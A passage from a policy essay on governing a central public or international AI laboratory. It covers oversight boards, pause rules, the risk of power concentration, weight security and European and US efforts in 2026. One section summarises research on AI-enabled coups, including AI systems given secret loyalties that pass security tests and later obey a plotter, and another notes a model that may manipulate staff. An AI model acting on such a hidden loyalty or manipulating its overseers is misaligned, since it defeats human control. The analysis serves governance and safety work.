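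- Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to be breaking clean air rules, and 20% more likely to have committed serious violations.
- Public water utilities had 14% more violations of health standards and 29% more violations of the rules on testing and reporting.

Public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules were also about 20% less likely to be fined. Regulators took formal action against public water utilities slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

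These differences are real but modest. About 5% of the power plants and hospitals were serious violators in a typical year, so a 20% increase means roughly one more violator per hundred facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. The study is hard to reconcile with the idea that public ownership makes an operator careful, but it does not show that companies are generally safer. All these operators also had an outside regulator, which a central AI laboratory might not have.

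Nuclear power offers a test of how a stronger profit motive affects safety. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors before and after the sale with those that did not change hands, which removes the effect of nationwide trends. Safety seems to have improved, even though the reactors produced more electricity and many people had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

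In an article about the study, Hausman reports that the reactors had fewer fires, fewer sudden power changes caused by malfunctions, and fewer serious penalties from the regulator, and that workers received less radiation. This is probably because a reactor earns a great deal while it is running and nothing during a shutdown. The old owners lost less from a shutdown because regulators let them recover their costs through prices.

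The safety improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Either way, there is little sign that safety got worse.

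This is also not a comparison of public and private ownership. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, describes the sellers as investor-owned utilities, so both groups had shareholders. Hausman also warns that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that the incentive works only if a strong regulator can close an unsafe plant. A dangerous AI model may keep earning money for months, so its owner would have less reason to be careful unless a regulator could take it off the market.

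### Deadlines at NASA

NASA has no shareholders, but it lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts. Challenger broke apart after launch in 1986. Columbia broke apart on its return in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

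A shortage of money was part of the problem. The shuttle programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover overspending on the International Space Station. To cope, NASA cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors.

SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* explains that in 2001, with the space station late and over budget, NASA also set a deadline with Congress of 19 February 2004 for launching a section called Node 2. Several employees complained to investigators about the pressure this caused, and the board called the deadline artificial. NASA had no sales to lose by missing it, but it could lose political support, as could an AI laboratory that had promised a government results by a certain date.

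The earlier disaster, Challenger, is even more relevant to a central laboratory. The commission that investigated it found that the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often. With several launchers, the country could have grounded one and used the others. If a country depended on one AI laboratory for its defence, its medical research and its lead over China, pausing that laboratory would halt work on all three.

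After Challenger, NASA set up a headquarters safety office but did not give it the direct authority that the commission had recommended. By 2003, according to the Columbia investigation board, the old habits had returned, including a "silent" safety programme. In September 2001 a senior NASA official told Congress that the risk of flying the shuttle had fallen by more than a factor of five. Columbia was lost 17 months later. One accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it is a reminder that public managers, like company boards, can easily mistake a good record for safety.

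### Secrecy at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State shows that a public laboratory can pollute when it is racing and working in secret. The army built Hanford in 1943 to make plutonium for the Manhattan Project, and it went on to produce about two thirds of the plutonium for American nuclear weapons. Companies operated the site under contract, but the government owned it and decided how much plutonium it made. DuPont, the first operator, took only a one-dollar fee, so it was not polluting for profit.

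Hanford's operators poured vast amounts of contaminated liquid into the ground and stored the most dangerous waste in 177 underground tanks. Decades later, the tanks still held about 56 million gallons, and roughly a million had leaked. In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion.

Some of the pollution was deliberate. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet bomb test, Hanford processed fuel that had cooled only briefly, partly because the military wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. This released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, several hundred times as much as the Three Mile Island accident released. People living nearby did not learn about it until 1986.

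Private companies have also left behind plenty of toxic waste, and wartime officials knew less about radiation than we do. But three features of Hanford could recur at a central AI laboratory. Fear of a foreign rival made speed seem more important than the neighbours' safety. Secrecy kept those neighbours from objecting. And from 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for production at the site, also set its safety rules.

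Even after outside regulators gained some authority over such sites, they had trouble punishing the government. Ohio tried to fine the Department of Energy over pollution at a uranium plant, but the Supreme Court ruled in April 1992 that the federal government was immune from such fines for past violations. That October, almost fifty years after Hanford began making plutonium, Congress changed the law to allow such fines for hazardous waste violations.

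## Who would oversee a single laboratory, and could it abuse its power?

To avoid Hanford's faults, a central AI laboratory would need overseers who can see what it is doing and order it to stop without losing their jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse describes in detail what such oversight might involve. She proposes seven safety features for a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should.

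She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, which covered prepared topics but could move beyond them. She doesn't report how many people she interviewed or which features each supported. The list is therefore her own informed proposal, and it is unclear how many experts would endorse it.

### Seven safety features

1. Reporting dangers upwards. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to alert the president to urgent threats. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
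2. Rules for pausing. The project would decide in advance which capabilities were intolerable, and both junior staff and the president could halt training. To move to the next stage, a technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe.
3. A board that can refuse. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of larger models and the use of new models inside the project. The committee that advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 had no such power, and the four physicists who advised it were not even full members.
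4. Auditors and risk estimators. An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one who oversaw the rebuilding of Afghanistan, would look for gaps in the safety work. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Its members would not manage the risks themselves, because people who want to go ahead may come to believe in a low estimate.
5. An office for intelligence and planning. It would track foreign AI programmes independently of the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify hurrying. It would also prepare for an American pause, a threat of war, China reaching AGI first, the theft of model weights, and a coup by people inside the project. In a long pause, Hastings-Woodhouse would have the United States tell China, ideally show it evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty.
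6. Research on verification. A government laboratory such as Sandia would develop ways to check that countries were obeying a treaty on AI, including chips that refuse to run forbidden computations. This team could work outside the project's security perimeter and with other countries. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way to test methods of measuring underground nuclear explosions.
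7. A plan for automated research. The board would approve limits on how much authority AI systems have and how far they may speed up the project's work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a 30-fold speedup could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. If the project had needed 1,000 hours a week, it would now need 30,000, or about 750 full-time reviewers.

Several of these features depend on judgements that experts dispute, such as how hard alignment is and how likely a catastrophe is. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and those who had tended to see the danger differently from those who had not. Whoever chooses the board therefore strongly influences its verdicts. A president who wanted approvals could appoint eminent professors who had never studied the dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse would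 require expertise in catastrophic risk specifically, which makes sense for judging safety cases but would probably make the board more cautious than the profession as a whole.

She also accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. Under her rules, the project would have to wait until somebody could, and she thinks it should prepare for that delay.

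### What a charter would have to settle

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately by contacting a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who raised the alarm might have to justify it to the auditors and risk estimators within an hour. If the auditors and estimators found the alarm credible, the board would hear about it within several more hours and decide whether to resume the run.

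Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power. Anyone who suspects a fault can pull a cord that stops the production line. The policy makes sense even if most alarms are false. If an hour's pause costs $500,000 and one alarm in 200 prevents a loss of $1 billion, 200 pauses cost $100 million and save $1 billion on average. A saboteur could abuse the power, but longer pauses would need senior approval.

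The president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes disconnecting the data centres from outside networks for security, so the order would have to go through the same designated colleague.

The technical board would vote before each main stage of training, before internal use, and before giving a model access to new systems or data. Releasing a model to the public is a separate decision, because a model that is safe inside a guarded building may still be dangerous when a billion people can use it. But if the laboratory never releases its best model, a few insiders will have abilities that nobody else has. A charter could therefore let the board veto an unsafe release but let elected representatives decide who should have access to a safe model.

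The voting rule matters too. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a supermajority for steps that may be irreversible. Suppose a board has five members, and each has an independent 30% chance of misjudging whether a model is safe.

| Votes needed to go ahead | Chance of approving an unsafe model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

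Requiring a fourth vote prevents most of the dangerous mistakes but also blocks nearly half of the safe models. The real benefit would be smaller, because members who read the same misleading test results will tend to make the same mistake. A supermajority also limits party control. One board that Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, with at most three from any one party. If such a board needed four votes to go ahead, at least one would have to come from outside the president's party.

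An international laboratory would also have to divide votes between countries. Intelsat weighted them by expected use. Suppose the United States has 40% of the votes and six partners have 10% each. If a simple majority can approve a training run, the United States needs only two partners, and the six partners together can approve a run against its wishes. If approval takes two thirds, the United States needs three partners, and the partners can approve nothing without it. Because the laboratory may need to stop suddenly, its charter could require two thirds of the votes to start a dangerous run but only one third to stop it. The United States alone, or any four partners, could then stop the run.

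But the country that hosts the data centre could ignore the vote. The other members would need physical leverage, such as control over the supply of replacement chips.

Legislatures can supervise only what they know about. For the most sensitive covert operations, American law lets the president inform just eight congressional leaders, who can hardly consult independent experts about what they hear. The laboratory's charter could instead assign oversight to committees whose staff had security clearances and technical training. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the defence department's inspector general, whose findings go to Congress twice a year and become public within 60 days, except for material that would harm national security. The public could also see the safety rules, the board's votes and the number of emergency pauses without learning how to build the model.

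All these overseers would need protection from dismissal, because a board that the president can replace after an unwelcome vote would do little to check the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, and in June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body on which Hastings-Woodhouse models her board.

Staff who see something wrong need a way to report it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for technical objections, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case. A representative could speak for employees who wanted to stay anonymous, and employees could appeal. She would also strengthen whistleblowing law, which now protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger". Such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree.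 One proposal she cites would require only a reasonable belief that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

Such protections would matter more at a single laboratory than at a company. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could look for work at a competitor, but researchers dismissed from an exclusive project would have no competitor to turn to. Revealing classified information can also lead to prison. Staff also couldn't threaten to leave together for another company, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, whether their aim was to strengthen safety or weaken it.

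### Using the laboratory against rivals or citizens

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan does not cover the concentration of power, although she thinks it deserves serious attention. She would limit the board to technical questions, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. The board could therefore stop the president from using an unsafe model, but not from using a safe one against political opponents.

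People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In a 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could make such cooperation unnecessary. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only them. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that military robots passed every security test and later followed a plotter's orders. A small group could also keep to itself AI with superhuman skill at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, and use it to gain power before anyone could respond.

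A single laboratory would make it much easier for one group to keep such abilities to itself, because no other developer could offer Congress, the courts or the opposition anything comparable. It would also make a secret loyalty more dangerous, since the army, the police and the tax office might all use the same model. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible if the central laboratory were the only supplier.

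Adam Thierer makes a broader case against public control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI outright, from "soft" versions, in which it takes shares in companies or part of their profits. In either case, he expects officials to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He thinks that competition between companies is how people discover which ideas work, and that ending it would slow innovation. He also fears that government control would threaten free speech. He would instead address concerns about AI through general taxes and regulations.

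The worry about speech has some precedent in American history. In 1917 Postmaster General Albert Burleson used wartime powers to bar *The Masses*, a socialist magazine, from the post, and it closed within months. The next year, the government also put Burleson in charge of the country's telephone and telegraph companies. An official who controlled the only frontier model could similarly decide which political questions it would answer, and for whom.

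Thierer's argument about innovation is weaker against a laboratory meant to slow AI development, because people who think AI is advancing too fast to be safe will see slower progress as a benefit. Regulation also gives governments power over AI, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when officials took its best models off the market. But a government that can only ban models is less dangerous than one that can also use its own models while banning everyone else's.

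### Can power over the laboratory be divided?

Supporters of a central laboratory can reply that private companies pose the same danger. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of technology companies already train the most powerful models, and a model with a secret loyalty could serve a chief executive as easily as a president. Voters can dismiss a president, but no shareholder can dismiss Zuckerberg. This is a good argument against a private monopoly, but it is less convincing while several companies have similar capabilities, because each can expose another's misconduct and sell a comparable model to those under threat. An abusive government laboratory would also combine the best AI with control of the police and the armed forces, which no company has.

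If several states ran the laboratory, they could check one another. Japanese officials working on site, for example, would object if the Americans used the model to spy on Japan. They would have less reason to object if the Americans used it against other Americans, or if all the members used it against a country outside the project. They could also do little more than object unless they had real power over the laboratory. America's allies would lack that power in Belfield's partnership.

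Dividing access to the model itself is more promising. The charter could forbid anyone from using an unrestricted version alone and require an outside body to record every use. Legislatures, courts and member states could get the same version as the executive, at the same time. Members could also hold separate parts of an encryption key, so that operators could load the weights only if, say, four of seven members supplied their parts.

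These measures have limits. Once the weights are running on the chips, whoever controls the building could lock the other members out. Equal access would not protect against a model with a secret loyalty, because Congress and the president would both be consulting it. Auditors would have to look for such loyalties with tools that the project had not supplied, and the available methods are imperfect. The access rules would also have to be in force before the laboratory had a decisive lead, because people who already have exclusive access to its capabilities are well placed to refuse to share them.

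Hastings-Woodhouse suggests planning for emergency shutdowns or military intervention in case of an attempted coup inside the project. That could work against a rogue manager, but a president plotting a coup would command both the project and the troops.

### Guarding the weights

Security against theft conflicts with several of these checks. One site seems easier to guard than five, but the risk from theft also depends on what a thief would gain. Suppose that three companies have nearly equal models and that a foreign intelligence service has an independent 20% chance of stealing each one. It then has a 49% chance of stealing at least one. A theft would be less likely with a single laboratory, even if extra attention from spies doubled that laboratory's risk to 40%.

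But a thief would also get more from the laboratory, because it would hold everybody's pooled secrets and might be further ahead. If stealing a company's model would advance a rival by six months and stealing the central laboratory's would advance it by twelve, the rival's expected gain would be 2.9 months from the companies and 4.8 from the laboratory. The laboratory would have to get its risk of theft below about 24% to bring the rival's expected gain under 2.9 months. Because nobody can take back stolen weights, Hastings-Woodhouse wants a plan for crisis talks with whoever has stolen them.

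A closed laboratory could protect its model's weights from theft by limiting how much data leaves the site, which companies that serve the public can't easily do. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes. If the site could send out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 2,000 days, more than five years, to transmit them. But if the laboratory answered a billion questions a day from the public, at five kilobytes per answer, it would send out five terabytes daily, and a thief could hide the weights in that traffic. Security is therefore easiest for a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself, but the rest of the world also has most reason to fear such a laboratory. Running weaker public models at separate sites would reduce this conflict, but only insiders would have access to the strongest model.

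Such defences also do little against a trusted employee who remembers the laboratory's methods and passes them on, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos. The usual response is to limit what each person knows. But a researcher who sees only a small part of the project is less likely to notice that it is dangerous or that somebody is misusing it.

Secrecy also shuts out people who might find mistakes. Academics and hobbyists have found many flaws in commercial models because anyone can use them. A secret laboratory could admit outside evaluators with security clearances, much as some companies now let outside evaluators work inside them. Even if these evaluators had to withhold technical details, they would need the right to publish their conclusions, such as that the board had approved a model against their advice. Otherwise the public would have to trust the laboratory's own account, as Hanford's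 neighbours did until 1986.

### A citizens' assembly

Most of the overseers discussed so far would work for the laboratory or for a government. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the laboratory and governments. They developed the idea with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

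Landemore and Tang don't think one world power has to control frontier AI to slow it down. They compare developers to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each developer prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the others to do so.

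Hunting the stag together can require a lot of trust. If a share of the stag is worth 3, a hare is worth 2 and catching nothing is worth 0, a hunter with one partner should stay only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to stay too. With four partners who decide independently, each must be more than 90% likely to stay, because 0.9⁴ is about two thirds.

Landemore and Tang conclude that pacing needs verification and a witness whom every side trusts. Evaluators hired by the companies to judge them by their own risk thresholds could not reassure a rival government. An assembly of ordinary people might do better, though its members would still depend on experts to know what was happening inside a data centre.

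Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, sets out a process that could begin quickly and become more thorough if time allowed:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask huge numbers of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft constitution for AI within months.
2. People from around the world would discuss and revise the draft with each other online, with AI systems guiding the conversation.
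3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, perhaps organised by the United Nations, would then approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

Parts of this have been tried on a small scale. In 2022 Meta organised online discussions about harassment in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. But Landemore admits that the users of a few chatbots may not represent humanity, and that AI models can distort people's views when summarising them. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own powers. The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which still influences what people demand of them.

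The American public may want more caution than its government does. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown. An assembly would not necessarily reach the same answer, because the polls worded their questions differently and people might change their minds after weeks of hearing evidence.

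A global assembly would face a harder political problem. If its membership matched the world's population, about 17 of every 100 members would come from China and four from the United States. The US government would probably not let such a body decide what happens to an American laboratory, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government.

An assembly would also be badly suited to some of the work. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that investigating a technical incident takes specialist knowledge, and that giving an assembly the details could create new dangers. Emergencies often need a faster response than a deliberating group can give. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the wider enthusiasm for randomly chosen assemblies, which meet for a limited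 time, and would pay more attention to the lasting groups through which citizens influence politics. A laboratory would find it harder to outwait a union, a political party or a campaign group than an assembly that disbanded after six months.

An assembly would be most useful to a central laboratory for deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the risk estimators put the chance that a new model kills everyone at 0.5%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is 41 million expected deaths. Technical experts can say whether 0.5% is a good estimate, but they have no special authority to decide whether possible cures for diseases justify the risk. An assembly could set the limit, and the laboratory's charter could forbid the board from approving any model that exceeds it.

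## Could a central laboratory be built now, and would it bind those outside it?

Europe has begun to set up a small joint AI laboratory. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. It will be a nonprofit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion. It says the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 and will work on frontier models to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers.

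So several governments can agree to set up a laboratory, but it is much less clear that they could afford one at the frontier or make anyone else stop frontier development.

### Money

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's initial funding | Over €1 billion | Private part spread over five years |
| CFG's proposed European laboratory | €30 billion to €35 billion | Three years |
| Anthropic's share sales, November 2026 | $119.5 billion | One week |
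| Anthropic's computing commitments | Roughly $800 billion | Several years |

Anthropic (2026) announced that its listing had raised $93.5 billion, not the $81.3 billion that first reports suggested, because the banks used their option to buy more shares. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus in October, found that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it should now have nearly $250 billion. The estimate of its computing commitments also comes from Mowshowitz. The Associated Press later reported a figure of $900 billion for computing power and infrastructure.

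Governments could afford CFG's laboratory, which would cost about €10.5 billion a year, or roughly 5% of the EU's annual budget. A public rival to Anthropic would need $100 billion a year, assuming Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments ran over eight years. That is about half the EU's budget but less than 2% of what the US government spends. On money alone, Europe can afford a serious research laboratory, but probably only the United States or China could afford a public frontier developer by itself.

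Anthropic also covers part of its costs from sales, which came to about $17 billion in the third quarter. A public laboratory that sold nothing would need taxpayers to cover all its costs. Selling its models would save taxpayers money but bring back the commercial reason to hurry.

### Chips and electricity

Chips are harder to get than money. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in the EU's eight shared supercomputers, most of them from older generations. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for the equivalent of 1.8 million by the end of that year. Because the EU spread its investments across countries, no single supercomputer could acquire more than about 5,000 of Nvidia's newest "superchips". CFG's laboratory would need 200,000. At the price in CFG's budget, EFAI could buy about 15,000 with €1 billion, leaving nothing for buildings, electricity or staff.

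The EU is trying to close this gap. In July 2026 it invited bids for seven very large data centres, which it calls gigafactories. They are due to start operating in mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). But private investors will own part of them, and the EU will probably control only as much of the computing power as it pays for. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* suggests giving one public research institution first claim on that share.

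Electricity supply would limit where the chips could go. A rack of 36 superchips draws about 130 kilowatts, so 200,000 superchips would need over 700 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a new grid connection of that size can take years.

A new laboratory would also have to compete for supplies with customers in which the suppliers own shares. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an affiliate of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC were among the seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately. They now make money when Anthropic grows, as well as when it buys chips. An American laboratory could avoid this problem because the government can order suppliers to serve it first, but a European one would have to wait or pay more.

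### People and secrets

CFG budgeted €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff. EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year, which would cover 320 people at that rate if it paid for nothing else. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki cite a study that found 55% of top AI talent was in the United States and Britain. They recommend first hiring a few famous researchers to attract others, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano.

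An American public laboratory would be closer to the experts but might find it harder to pay them, because most federal salaries stop at about $200,000. The usual solution is to let a contractor run the laboratory and set the pay, as at Los Alamos. Some researchers who believe in the project might accept a government salary anyway, since a person who already owns $44 million of Anthropic shares can afford to.

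The companies' methods may be the hardest thing to acquire. Frontier developers keep many of their training techniques secret, and a laboratory that started without them would spend its first years rediscovering them. Governments could ask companies to share these techniques, but a company that agreed would give up much of its lead. Governments could also demand them, but in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the US government may have to pay for taking them.

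A laboratory that studied only safety would need much less of this. Reddel and Pataki think it could overtake the companies in making AI trustworthy, because the companies invest far more in capability than in safety. It would still need access to strong models, but it could do useful work with a few thousand chips.

### Time

EFAI should open within about seven months of its launch, whereas CERN took five years to found and ITER took 21. But EFAI could open quickly and still not reach the frontier. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports an estimate that an EU envoy gave at the end of November. If the envoy is right, Europe's chance to catch up will end between November 2027 and May 2028, before the gigafactories are due to open.

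CFG suggests starting in rented data centres and moving to the gigafactories later, which would save time. But Reddel and Pataki warn that the EU chronically delivers infrastructure late, in energy, transport and telecoms as well as computing. Europe has already missed their target of catching up with the leading companies by 2026. American models are rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones, so a laboratory two years behind the leaders would be behind both countries.

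The United States could move faster by taking over existing laboratories. But Congress took a year after the atomic bombings of August 1945 to pass the law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. The upper end of Amodei's September forecast for AI agents able to take over the internet was also a year.

### How RAISE shrank

European politics has already turned one proposed laboratory into something much smaller. The research council that von der Leyen promised in 2024 became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. CFG hoped RAISE would become the research arm of its proposed CERN for AI, with elite teams in one place, a large share of public computing power and enough independence to pay competitive wages.

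RAISE began as a pilot with €107 million, according to Breizh-info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The article also mentions more than €3 billion a year by 2028, but that is a target for all EU spending on AI research. In October 2026 RAISE opened three online platforms. One, the RAISE Hub, helps scientists find colleagues, data and computing power, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Sanofi among the first organisations to pledge gifts in kind to RAISE, such as software licences, computing time and training. Mistral and CERN will also build a large AI model for physics as part of RAISE.

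This could help many scientists, but it is a website, not a laboratory, and it fails most of the tests that Hoos and Irgens set for a real CERN. No treaty guarantees its money, some of its resources come from companies, and it does not bring people and machines together. EFAI is closer to what they want because it would be a laboratory, but companies have promised most of its announced funding, and Hoos and Irgens want only public money.

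### How the United States could take control

An American government that wanted a central laboratory could buy the existing ones, use emergency powers, or ask Congress for a new law.

The government could not gain control of Anthropic by buying its shares on the stock market, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders and the trust. The founders of Google and Meta have similar protection. The government would therefore need the consent of a few people at each company, who could set their own price or refuse.

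The government could use the Defense Production Act to give a public laboratory priority for chips, or to make a company accept a contract for particular work. The original act of 1950 also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. Another provision, which could help a voluntary merger, lets companies make government-approved agreements for national defence and gives them a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. AI companies might be able to pool safety research in the same way if officials accepted it as a defence need.

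A president who seized the companies without a law authorising it would face the precedent of the steel case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Under Justice Robert Jackson's opinion, now the usual guide, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had rejected a power to seize factories in labour disputes. It has never rejected a takeover of AI companies, but a court could treat the expiry of the old requisition power as a sign that Congress did not want presidents to have such a power.

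Congress could centralise frontier AI development by law, as it has centralised other industries in different ways. During the First World War the government ran the railways for 26 months and paid their owners a rent based on their average income over three earlier years. In 1946 Congress made all fissionable material government property and banned private companies from owning the plants that produced it. The railway formula would suit taxpayers better than AI investors, because a company that has earned little so far would receive almost nothing. Its owners would sue for the market value.

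Anthropic's value has risen quickly. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. By 1 December the shares were above $110, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), which implies a value of nearly $2 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI together would now cost about $3.2 trillion, almost half of what the federal government spends in a year. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5%, interest alone would be about $145 billion a year.

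The government would own valuable companies in return, but their value would depend mainly on continued growth. Investors pay these prices because they expect rapid progress and enormous sales. A laboratory that went slowly for safety's sake would lose part of the value taxpayers had just paid for, giving the finance ministry a reason to object.

A ban would be far cheaper than a takeover. The government usually owes nothing when it forbids a harmful activity, even if owners lose money. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the government could ban the sale of objects made with eagle feathers without compensating traders who already owned some. A law that reserved the most dangerous training for a public laboratory, but let companies keep their existing models and customers, might therefore cost the Treasury little beyond the laboratory. AI companies would argue that the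 law had taken their main asset, and nobody knows how the courts would decide a case of that size.

### What governments agreed in 2026

No American law can bind China, but the two governments talked about AI twice in the autumn. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump gave no details, while China, in its account, said only that AI should stay "always under human control".

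US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). Neither meeting produced a limit on training or a plan to share a laboratory. The incident channel is probably the most useful result, because each side can use it to tell the other about an accident before anyone mistakes it for an attack.

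On 22 September the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check that countries obeyed them, and convene governments when AI crossed agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, so few of the companies that such a body would have to inspect are based in the signatory countries.

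On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His request does not bind them, and the United States or China could veto a binding decision in the Security Council, where both are permanent members.

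Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

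France did not sign the September statement, which called for compulsory tests, but it signed the softer Paris Call and then helped launch EFAI. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands backed both the September statement and EFAI. These three countries seem to want both stricter rules for frontier developers and a frontier developer of their own.

### One more competitor

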